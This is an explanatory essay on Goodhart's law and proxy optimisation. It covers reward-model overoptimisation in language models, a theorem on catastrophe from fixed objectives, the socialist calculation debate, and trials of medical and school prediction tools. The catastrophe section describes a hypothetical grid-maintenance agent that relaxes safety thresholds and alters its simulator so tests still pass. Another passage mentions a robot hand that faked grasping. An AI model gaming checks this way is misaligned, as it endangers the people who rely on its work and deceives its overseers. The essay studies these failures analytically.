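In general, the share of the gain that is real equals the variance of the benefits divided by the variance of the scores. This ratio is ρ², the squared correlation between score and benefit.

Litowitz and colleagues use the fixed ratio from this model to argue against relying on scale. They conclude that "stronger optimization does not help" and that only a better proxy does. But the true benefit in the table keeps rising, and they acknowledge elsewhere that the real gain grows along with the waste. Their formula supports only the weaker claim that searching harder brings smaller and smaller improvements. For example, if the official halved the variance of the errors, the best of 1,000 versions would have an average benefit of about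 2.6 instead of 2.3. To get the same improvement from searching alone, she would have to test about 6,500 versions.

The official will still be disappointed if she takes the scores at face value, because she will expect 4.6 from the best of 1,000 versions and get 2.3. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in 2006. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

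The disappointment can affect her choice. Suppose she could instead buy an established course with a known benefit of 3. If she tests only 10 versions, the winner usually scores below 3, so she buys the established course. If she tests 1,000, the winner almost always scores above 3, so she uses the winner and gets a benefit of 2.3 on average. The wider search makes her decision worse, even though all the errors are normal and independent.

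Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge. In this example, she should halve every score before comparing it with the established course. If some tests are noisier than others, the correction can also change which version ranks first. A score of 4 with an error variance of 3 implies an expected benefit of 1, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 implies 1.5.

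### Errors that defeat the search

Even if she ignores the established course, a wider search can reduce the true benefit when the errors have a different distribution. Suppose the scores are exact except for recording mistakes, which add at least 10 points to one version in 100, at least 100 points to one in 1,000, at least 1,000 points to one in 10,000, and so on. This distribution has a heavy tail, like the one in Weitzman's argument about climate change.

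| Versions tested | Winner's average true benefit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

With 1,000 versions of the course, she almost certainly picks the one with the largest recording mistake. Since the mistakes have nothing to do with quality, she ends up with a course about as good as one picked at random, rather than an unusually bad one.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies such cases by what happens to the goal as the required score rises without limit. In the benign case, the score becomes less and less informative about the goal among high scorers, but the goal still rises towards its maximum. In the weak case, the goal's average stays below some level short of its maximum. In the strong case, that average falls to its minimum. The paper also describes a case with no Goodhart effect, where the score stays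 informative and the goal reaches its maximum.

The official's normally distributed errors are benign. Across all versions, the correlation between score and benefit is 0.71. Among the very few versions that score above 10, the correlation is about 0.13, but the average benefit is about 5. The recording mistakes are an example of the weak case.

Harm below the level of a random choice requires some dependence between the error and the goal. Courses that drill students for the test, for instance, may leave less time to teach them anything useful. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi give the average benefit at high scores as the score multiplied by

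(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the benefits, b the variance of the errors and c their covariance. Their result assumes that benefits vary more than errors do, which keeps this number positive. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the number is −0.25. The best-scoring of 1,000 versions would then be about 1.1 points worse than the average version.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case combines dependence with a heavy tail. Benefits are never negative and average 1, and errors tend to be largest for the least beneficial versions. In a simple form of the example, the average benefit is about 0.1 among versions scoring above 10 and about 0.01 among those scoring above 100.

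When errors are independent of the benefits, a heavier tail makes the outcome worse, but in this example a lighter tail makes the benefit fall faster, because a very large error is then plausible only for a version that is almost worthless. So the official needs to know how large the errors can get and how they are related to the benefits.

### Experiments on language models

Companies that train chatbots choose among answers in much the same way. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. KL divergence measures how far training has moved the chatbot from its starting point.

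Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising a proxy harder affects the true objective. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) to predict the labels, and optimised a language model against each smaller one. They could score the language model's answers with the 6-billion-parameter model at any point, so they could see how much of each gain on the proxy was also a gain on the true objective.

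They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the highest-scoring one, just as the official picks a course. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it produces higher-scoring answers.

With both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the true gain:

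- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The number α is how fast the true score rises at first, and β is how fast the improvement fades. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers would give the largest gain in the true score, and picking the best of 24 million would give no gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original language model had the same effect as stopping early.

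Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore useful for tracking optimisation within one method, but not for comparing how hard two methods have optimised.

Independent normal errors can't explain why the true score fell, because with such errors it would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think the main reason is that optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when the extra length no longer helps.

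The same pattern appeared in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Models that were free to move far from their starting point often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest models deteriorated most easily, and correcting for a bias towards long summaries did not solve the problem.

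### What a limited number of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the number of comparisons affects the true gain. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model.

In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given question with probability p. A judge compares M pairs of answers, which someone has chosen without knowing their rewards. The starting policy also picks answers without knowing their rewards. An optimised policy may use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy can be at most K. Aouad and colleagues prove that

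expected true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof finds two limits and takes the smaller. For the limit based on K, it uses a standard inequality that bounds how far an average can shift when a probability distribution changes. For normal rewards, this inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

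M limits the expected gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM on average are relevant. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so picking one of those gives an expected gain of zero. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best relevant answer in the comparisons. The best of 2pM normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

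Suppose σ is 1, one answer in 100 is relevant, and the judge makes 300,000 comparisons. Then 2pM is 6,000 and log(1 + 2pM) is about 8.7, so the gain can't exceed 4.2. Raising K from 4 to 8 lifts the limit from 2.8 to 4.0. Raising K beyond 8.7 doesn't lift the limit, because even a policy that always found the best answer in the comparisons could do no better. Best-of-n reaches this point at about 16,000 answers.

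More comparisons raise the limit only slowly. Ten times as many raise it from 4.2 to 4.7. To double it, the judge would need to make more than 200 billion times as many.

Aouad and colleagues also show that choosing comparisons well can bring the gain close to the upper limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the judge can compare every pair among 774 answers and so rank them completely. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer that its budget allows. The gain grows at the same rate as the upper limit, and when K and M are large it is smaller by a factor of at most about √2. It grows at the same rate even when the judge sometimes prefers the worse answer, as long as answers are ranked by the share of comparisons they win.

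The formula limits the gain, but it doesn't imply that the true reward will fall once K is too large. In the construction, the proxy is each answer's expected true reward given the comparisons, and with such a proxy a larger budget can never lower the expected true reward. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models whose scores differ from these expectations, just as people's probabilities can be wrong when the true model is missing from their list.

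To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the judge compared them in 300 pairs per question, or 300,000 pairs in all. The researchers then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For 128 new questions, each proxy picked the answer it rated best from up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest true gain it reached.

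They fitted four curves to these peaks. R² is the share of the peaks' variation that a curve accounts for. The figures are for the smallest proxy, with an error-free judge.

| True gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, so extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. The two best-fitting curves, √(log M) and log M, are harder to tell apart because they are very similar over this range. With an accurate judge, the predicted curve fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. When the researchers made the judge unreliable, changing about a third of its choices, R² fell to around 0.95 or 0.96, and log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

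The experiment also leaves part of the formula untested, because the researchers fitted each curve's height and slope to the data instead of calculating them from σ and p. As in the earlier experiment, the judge was a model rather than a person.

### Can anyone tell when to stop?

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(pM). A developer knows M, the number of comparisons she has, but p is a theoretical quantity for how well comparisons on some questions carry over to others. She would have to estimate p or watch for the point where true quality stops improving.

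Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate this point in advance. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, and limits on data, model size and computing power prevent training from producing a system that perfectly pursues what they did write down. Unless someone can describe the resulting gap mathematically, Maier and colleagues see no way to distinguish it from one that leads to the strong form of Goodhart's law. They consider the strong form the plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

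Their argument gives good reason not to assume that the gap between proxy and goal is harmless. But the worst case isn't likely just because we can't tell which case applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that normally distributed errors stay harmless under many kinds of dependence, as long as the goal varies more than the error. Gao and colleagues also predicted how the true score would behave well beyond the range they had used to choose their formula.

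However, they could do this only because they had the judge's true scores, and Aouad and colleagues used their judge to find each peak. The proxy rises both before and after the peak, so a developer who can see only the proxy needs some other evidence about the true objective to find the peak, even if only from a small sample.

### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

In these experiments, optimising too hard produced worse answers but no disasters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which it would be disastrous.

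They describe a very capable AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its designer rewards it when the grid has few outages and the software passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent relaxes the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The grid now has fewer outages but is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid both tricks once she knew of them, but there may be far too many others to list in advance.

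In the formal version, an outcome is a complete future, and the true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent a fixed proxy reward, which also depends only on outcomes, before the agent learns how the world works. The agent learns exactly what each course of action would lead to, then takes the one with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare a robot with random controls to a superintelligent robot with a random objective. The first falls over and leaves the world much as it was. The second might rearrange the whole world into something with almost no value to anyone. They define a catastrophe as an average value below a threshold that lies between the values of these two outcomes. On this definition, the danger comes from competence, since an incompetent agent can't do much damage.

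The theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold. A simple case shows where the minimum comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is good and the rest are worthless. The outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which.

The agent chooses the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group. To get a good outcome half the time, the designer must therefore make the proxy rank a good outcome first in about half the groups. This takes about 4 bits per group, the KL divergence of a 1 in 2 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance, so she needs about 4,000 bits in total.

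In the general theorem, the minimum is

(1 / attainability) × KL divergence.

Attainability is the highest probability, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The KL divergence is between a probability equal to the safety threshold and a probability equal to the value of pursuing a random objective plus half its standard deviation.

If attainability were one in a billion and the other numbers stayed the same, the designer would need about 4 billion bits (500 megabytes). A comparison between two options provides at most one bit, so she would need at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes to be sure that at least one is attainable.

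Their estimate depends heavily on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. This is unrealistic, since someone who dislikes a future in which everybody has been poisoned will dislike similar futures too. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups whose members all have the same value. They argue that the requirement stays enormous, because if one exact outcome is unattainable, similar ones probably are too.

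That is plausible for narrow groups of futures but not for broad ones. An agent could probably keep the grid running in almost any world, but could rarely bring about one exact future. If it could reach some broad group in half of all possible worlds, the first factor in the formula would be at most 2 instead of a billion. However, it is hard to find broad groups in which people value every future equally. The futures in which the grid keeps running are not such a group, because in some of them the agent has removed every safety check. How far human preferences generalise is therefore the main open question about the theorem's practical importance.

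The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is valuable, and that the agent knows exactly how the world works, which no present system does. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and then leave the system unchanged, so it isn't explicitly maximising an objective when people use it. They leave to future work whether it may still behave as though it were.

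Some objectives fall outside the theorem because they don't depend on outcomes alone. Marklund and colleagues give the example of training a system to imitate people's actions. Another would be rewarding an agent for changing little compared with what would have happened without it, since this comparison depends on how the world works. But Marklund and colleagues see the main attraction of superintelligence as finding ways to do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and imitation can't easily produce that.

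They also prove that a limited amount of optimisation can be safe and useful. Suppose several uninformed policies look equally good in advance, but some are better than others. Then, however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some degree of optimisation will give a better result than any uninformed policy. Their proof uses a proxy that combines a weak signal about the true reward with a lot of independent normal noise. As with the official's courses, selecting lightly on such a proxy helps on average. But the theorem shows only that a suitable amount of optimisation exists, and a designer would still have to find it.

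### Staying uncertain about the objective

The catastrophe theorem applies to an objective that the designer fixes before the agent starts to learn. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead keep learning what the designer wants. It could learn from her corrections as she watches it act, from asking her about outcomes it is unsure of, and from evidence about her wishes in the world around it.

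In Savage's terms, the decision maker now treats the proxy as evidence about her utility instead of as the utility itself. The doctor who maximised patient satisfaction can do this. In her table, patients with condition Y scored treatment 2 at 8 and treatment 1 at 0. Suppose she now thinks there is a 50% chance that these scores equal the health benefits and a 50% chance that the true benefits are 1 and 3.

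Treatment 2 then has an expected health benefit of 4.5 for a Y patient, compared with 1.5 for treatment 1, so she still gives treatment 2. If she learned from a follow-up study which possibility was right, she could choose the better treatment and expect a benefit of 5.5, so the study is worth 1 per Y patient. Good's theorem applies again because the link between satisfaction and health is now one of the facts she is uncertain about. A doctor who was sure that satisfaction is the same as health would see no value in the study.

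Gao and colleagues estimated how much repeated checking could help when training a language model. A developer could divide the same total movement into k rounds, collecting fresh judgements and training a new reward model for each, instead of optimising against a single reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, this adds β × d × log k to the true gain from reinforcement learning, so ten rounds would add about 3.3 times as much as two. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, and the formula must fail when the rounds become very short. New rounds also don't recover the gain lost to ordinary noise.

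The judgements have to contain information about the true objective. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, without grasping it. More feedback from people watching the same video would have encouraged the same behaviour, but a second camera or a force sensor could have shown that the hand wasn't grasping the ball. Similarly, the doctor could not learn from more satisfaction scores whether her patients were getting better.

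Staying uncertain also helps only if the possibilities she considers include something close to the truth and she can still act on what she learns. The official can replace a bad course next year, but a grid operator can't undo a blackout. An agent running a grid would therefore need to recognise that a change to the safety thresholds was worth asking about, and ask before making it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this kind of continual learning would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

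## Could a large enough computer plan an economy?

Planning an economy requires a model of how everything in it can be made and an objective that ranks the possible results. Economists have argued for more than a century about whether calculation could make up for a missing model or objective.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument in 1920, when he claimed that socialist planners could not make rational decisions about production. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) explain in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* that Mises accepted that a lone farmer can weigh hunting against raising cattle in his head. But people building a railway must choose among countless combinations of steel, land, labour and machines. Mises thought that without market prices for these, planners would have no common unit for comparing costs, even if they meant well and already knew which final goods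 people needed.

### Lange's computer and Hayek's objection

Earlier economists had shown that a system of simultaneous equations could describe an efficient socialist economy. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to solve these equations without doing the mathematics. A planning board would announce prices, raise them for goods in short supply and lower them for goods in surplus, until supply matched demand in every market.

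By 1967, in *The Computer and the Market*, Lange thought this procedure was out of date. Economists had said that nobody could solve so many equations. He now replied, "so what's the trouble?", since he thought a computer would solve them in less than a second. He regarded the market as an early computing device that finds the same solution slowly, with booms and slumps along the way. He conceded that some economies might have too many goods for any computer, and that planners should check their forecasts against what people buy.

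Friedrich Hayek had already objected on different grounds in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), arguing that nobody has all the data on resources, techniques and preferences. He agreed that if one person did, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But a shipper knows which vessel would otherwise sail half empty, and a storekeeper knows which spare stock could cover an interruption in supplies. Statistics omit such details, so Hayek wanted the person on the spot to make the decisions.

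That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought knowing prices was enough. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. People also discover some things only because they trade and compete. For instance, nobody may know that a cheaper material can replace tin until the higher price makes it worth looking for one.

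Cottrell and Cockshott describe two histories of this dispute. Leading economists of the 1940s and 1950s thought Lange had won, because planners could in principle find the right prices. Don Lavoie argued in 1985 that Lange had solved the problem only for a static economy, while Mises and Hayek were asking how people adjust when techniques and tastes keep changing. On Lavoie's view, faster computers would not help, because nobody can write down the equations. Cottrell and Cockshott reject both histories and argue that computing power does matter. How much it matters depends on whether the difficulty lies in the size of the calculation, the inputs or the objective.

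### The size of the calculation

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed what is now called linear programming after he was asked to help plan plywood production. The method finds the plan with the highest total value when resources are limited and outputs grow in proportion to inputs.

Suppose a planner has 1,000 metres of cloth and 1,000 hours of labour. A coat takes 2 metres and 4 hours, and a blanket takes 3 metres and 1 hour. She values a coat as much as two blankets. If c is the number of coats and b the number of blankets, she wants the largest possible 2c + b, subject to

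- cloth: 2c + 3b ≤ 1,000
- labour: 4c + b ≤ 1,000.

The best plan is 200 coats and 200 blankets, with a total value of 600. The solution also gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much one more unit would add to that total. It is 0.2 for a metre of cloth and 0.4 for an hour of labour. A tailor can use these prices without knowing anything else about the plan. If she finds a way to save an hour on each coat by using an extra 1.5 metres of cloth, the hour is worth 0.4 and the cloth 0.3, so the change is worth making.

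A real economy has far more goods. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, works out how the calculation grows. For the fastest methods then known, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough rises roughly as n³·⁵, where n is the number of quantities to choose. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Good software in 2012 could handle that many quantities in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously reduced to one second.

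But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With 1,000 locations, n is 1,000 times larger and the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly 1,000 years. Allowing an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the time. Calculating only the shadow prices and letting managers do the rest is, as far as anyone knows, just as hard.

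Cottrell and Cockshott had reached a much lower figure in 1993. They considered 10 million products and a supercomputer from the mid-1980s.

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Solve the equations exactly | 1.5 million years |
| Improve an approximate solution 20 times | 3 years |
| Do the same, but skip the inputs each product doesn't use | 17 minutes |

The last method is fast because a product might have 100 direct inputs instead of 10 million. In a follow-up essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi objects that a related method of Cockshott's solves an easier problem, and the objection applies here too. In the example, a planner could use this kind of calculation to find that 200 coats and 200 blankets require 1,000 metres of cloth and 1,000 hours of labour, but would still have to decide how many of each to make, and by which technique.

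The best recent case for planning is Dapprich and Greenwood's *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024). They report a 2019 projection by Cockshott that a modern supercomputer could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes. So far, researchers have calculated such plans only for small test economies.

Shalizi doesn't regard his 1,000 years as a permanent barrier either. He says the difficulty is one of scale, not principle, and his figure rests on a worst-case guarantee, so real problems may take less time. Solution times can also fall quickly. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that better algorithms and faster machines cut the time needed to solve one production-planning problem from 82 years in 1988 to about a minute in 2003.

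Fixed costs are a harder problem because they break the assumption that costs rise in proportion to output. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much empty as full, and the planner can't run half of it. If the planner must choose which of 50 possible routes to run, there are over a quadrillion combinations. Airlines find good schedules anyway, but no known method is fast for every problem of this kind. More computing makes size less of an obstacle, but nobody has shown that it removes the obstacle for a whole economy.

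### Getting the inputs

A faster computer can't check whether its inputs are true. Suppose the manager of the coat workshop reports that a coat takes 5 hours instead of 4 because she wants an easy target. The best plan on these figures is about 154 coats and 231 blankets, which has a value of 538 instead of 600 and leaves 154 hours of labour unused. The shadow prices are also wrong, at 0.31 for an hour of labour and 0.23 for a metre of cloth. The tailor would therefore reject her own improvement, because it appears to save labour worth 0.31 but use cloth worth 0.35.

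Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with such lies. The planner could reward managers for honest reports, but she would have to let them keep some of the benefit. Honest records also take work to prepare. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) mentions a researcher in a 1973 book on Soviet planning who complained that cleaning data took 90% of his time.

Sensors and checkout records make some lies easier to catch, and they give head offices information that only local people used to have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that artificial intelligence will extend this to skills and hunches that people can't easily put into words. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer always bought peppermint ice cream. Staff at Walmart's headquarters can now look for such patterns in the company's sales data.

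Their formal model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what her neighbourhood likes. Their version of Hayek's argument is that if only she can hold that knowledge, the chain does better when she owns her café, because she could still profit from her effort after a quarrel with headquarters.

If headquarters can copy her knowledge, the comparison changes. Let λ be how many times more valuable her extra effort becomes when headquarters controls both cafés together. Let α be the share of its original value that she could obtain on her own. Leaving out a part of her reward that is the same either way, her incentive is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

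λ > 1 + 3α.

For example, if she could get half the value on her own, joint control would have to make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it is the owner, so central ownership can be better even below this threshold.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could also flow from headquarters to local owners. Much of a café chain's expertise in marketing and supply is at headquarters. If artificial intelligence gave a local owner the same expertise, she might no longer need the chain. He also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. He is right to be cautious, since a model with one headquarters and two managers leaves out most of what a national planner would have to do.

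Copied knowledge also goes out of date unless somebody keeps learning. The economist Daron Acemoglu suggested in a 2023 article that artificial intelligence (AI) may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument. But according to the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a later model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar gives a reason to worry about relying on AI. In the model, people add to general knowledge while learning for their own purposes. When AI agents reduce people's reason to learn, the shared stock of knowledge shrinks and can eventually disappear. This is a theoretical possibility rather than a measured trend, but it supports Hayek's view that knowledge depends on what people have a reason to find out.

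The same issue arises with new techniques. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that computation cannot replace discovery through market competition. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that a computer can start with a long list of workable techniques and find the economical ones. For techniques not yet on the list, shadow prices can guide inventors, as they guided the tailor.

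This is a good answer to Mises, who thought planners would have no way to compare costs, but it doesn't explain why anyone would risk time and materials on an idea that may fail. Nikolai Wenzel and Steven Phelan point out that private owners keep the profits and bear the losses, so they have reason to experiment and to be careful. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest extra consumption goods or different social norms as substitutes, but they admit that existing proposals do not directly address how planners would encourage innovation, and that Dapprich's model plans totals for whole sectors, without the local detail Hayek had in mind.

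### Choosing what to maximise

The planner assumed that a coat was worth two blankets. With other values, the same cloth and labour lead to very different plans.

| Value of a coat, in blankets | Best plan |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 333 blankets and no coats |
| 2 | 200 coats and 200 blankets |
| 5 | 250 coats and no blankets |

A computer can solve all three versions equally well, and no data on cloth or labour will show which to use. Kantorovich replaced values with fixed proportions, such as one coat for every blanket, but planners still have to choose the proportions. Lange suggested maximising the growth of national income, but coats and blankets can be added into a single income only after someone has priced them. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990) takes the planners' targets as given.

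Shalizi doubts that anyone, planner or dictator, has real preferences over millions of goods in thousands of places. Voting doesn't solve the problem, because majority preferences can be circular. Suppose three equal groups of citizens rank three plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no plan beats both of the others. Citizens could vote on short summaries instead, but officials would then fill in the details according to their own values.

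Even a plan that everyone supports can disappoint people, because they often misjudge what they will want. Shalizi concludes that planners need continual feedback from consumers, and that markets provide it through what sells and what doesn't.

Dapprich and Greenwood accept the need for feedback. In the system they describe, people receive tokens that they can spend only on consumer goods. Planners adjust each good's token price until the good just sells out, then compare that price with its shadow cost. If coats sell out at 3 tokens and their shadow cost is equivalent to 2, the next plan includes more coats. Machine learning could improve the plan's targets by forecasting demand from past purchases.

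Shalizi says he can't see how exchanging tokens for goods differs from a market. For consumer goods it differs little, but nobody in this system buys or sells steel or factories. Mises thought markets for such goods were indispensable, so the proposal still answers part of his challenge.

The forecasts are also limited because sales records show what people bought from the goods on offer at the prices they faced, which may not show what they would buy in other conditions. The records contain no direct information about products that have never been on sale. Robert Murphy argued in 2006 that a planner would have to consider infinitely many possible products, including holidays on Mars. Cottrell, Cockshott and Greg Michaelson replied that entrepreneurs can't consider infinitely many products either. That answers the objection about infinity, but consumers still need someone willing to try offering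 things that past sales give no reason to expect them to want.

### Planning inside firms

Large firms already plan a great deal. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars looking at Earth through a telescope that shows organisations as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green, because most people work inside organisations, where managers direct them. *Stick to the Plan* (James, 2019) compares Amazon's internal planning with the Soviet Union's.

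These firms show that people can plan on a very large scale, but their planners have advantages that a national planner lacks. They can look up the price of steel, which reflects what other buyers would do with it, and they can use profit as their objective. If they misjudge what customers want, sales fall, and a competitor may take over the business. A national planner would have to find substitutes for the outside prices, the profit objective and the competitors.

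Profit is itself a proxy, because it depends on what people will pay, which reflects how much money they have as well as how much they need something. Suppose a pharmacy has one dose of a medicine left. A poor patient needs it to survive but can pay only $50, while a rich patient would pay $500 to relieve a mild complaint. A seller who maximises profit gives it to the rich patient, and a faster or better-informed market would only get it to that patient sooner. If the two had equal wealth, their bids would be a much better guide to need. Shalizi therefore thinks markets work best alongside a more equal distribution of money. The token system depends on the distribution of tokens in the same way.

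Market prices also leave out harms that nobody has to pay for, such as smoke from a factory. A planner can include a limit on smoke in a linear program, and the limit's shadow price is the value of the output it prevents. Governments can do something similar in a market by capping emissions and letting firms trade permits. In both cases, somebody has to choose the limit before a computer or market can find the most efficient way to meet it.

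## Has better measurement or prediction improved outcomes in practice?

Researchers can run randomized trials of a hospital monitor, a drug or a weather forecast, though not of a faster planning computer for a whole economy. Some of these trials have followed people long enough to see whether they ended up better off. The results depend on whether an effective action existed, whether the information could change what people did, whether the target was what they really wanted, and whether anyone found out how things turned out. The cases here are illustrations, so the number of successes does not show how often better information helps.

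### Accurate information without a clear benefit

A pulmonary artery catheter is a thin tube that doctors thread through the heart into the artery leading to the lungs. It measures the pressure there and how much blood the heart pumps. According to *Obituary*, a history of the device, doctors in the 1980s used it on 20% to 40% of seriously ill hospital patients, although nobody had established that it was safe, accurate or beneficial.

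The PAC-Man trial took 1,041 patients in 65 British intensive care units whose doctors thought they needed a pulmonary artery catheter, and randomly assigned half of them to get one. *An evaluation of the clinical and cost-effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters* (Harvey, Stevens and colleagues, 2006) reports that 68.4% of the catheter group died in hospital, against 65.7% of the others. Chance could easily produce that difference. The result is compatible with the catheter causing anything from about 3 fewer deaths per 100 patients to about 8 more.

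Information is valuable only if it can change a choice, and the catheter's measurements did change treatment. Within two hours of inserting the catheter, doctors altered the treatment of 80% of patients, usually by giving extra fluid or adjusting drugs that support the circulation, but these changes didn't lead to better survival.

Harvey and colleagues consider several reasons why the catheter did not help patients. Doctors may have misread its measurements, since 496 North American physicians had averaged only 67% on a test about the catheter. But patients did no better in units that had used it more often, which is evidence against this explanation. Doctors may instead have read the measurements correctly but followed a mistaken theory of how to respond, or the patients may have been too ill for any change in treatment to save them.

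An earlier Canadian trial makes it less likely that doctors simply lacked a plan for using the catheter measurements. In that trial, doctors treated the catheter group according to set goals. *Cardiac Output Assessed by Invasive and Minimally Invasive Techniques* reports that this group received more drugs and transfusions than the comparison group, with no difference in deaths.

An important limitation of PAC-Man is that it largely compared the catheter with less invasive monitoring, because about four in five patients were in units that could use other devices to measure blood flow in the comparison group. In the units without that option, 71% of patients with the catheter died, compared with 66% of those without it, but 212 patients are too few for a firm conclusion.

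A health service still has to decide whether to keep buying catheters. Harvey and colleagues estimated that withdrawing them would cost £2,985 for each extra year of healthy life, which British health officials would consider good value. This estimate is uncertain, but someone who maximises expected utility should act on her best estimate. *Characteristics of pulmonary artery catheter use in multicenter ICUs in Japan* cites a 68% fall in catheter use between 1999 and 2013. Doctors still use catheters for some heart patients, including groups that the trials did not cover.

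Schools have had a similar experience with predictions. In 2012 Wisconsin introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each student to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) examined records of over 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021. The predictions were good, with nearly 97% of students rated low-risk graduating on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk.

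To test whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. These students had almost the same predicted risk, but only those on one side got the label. The comparison suggested that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5% (95% confidence interval −2% to 12%). The system may therefore have helped, but it may also have had no effect. The comparison provides little evidence about students far from the cut-off.

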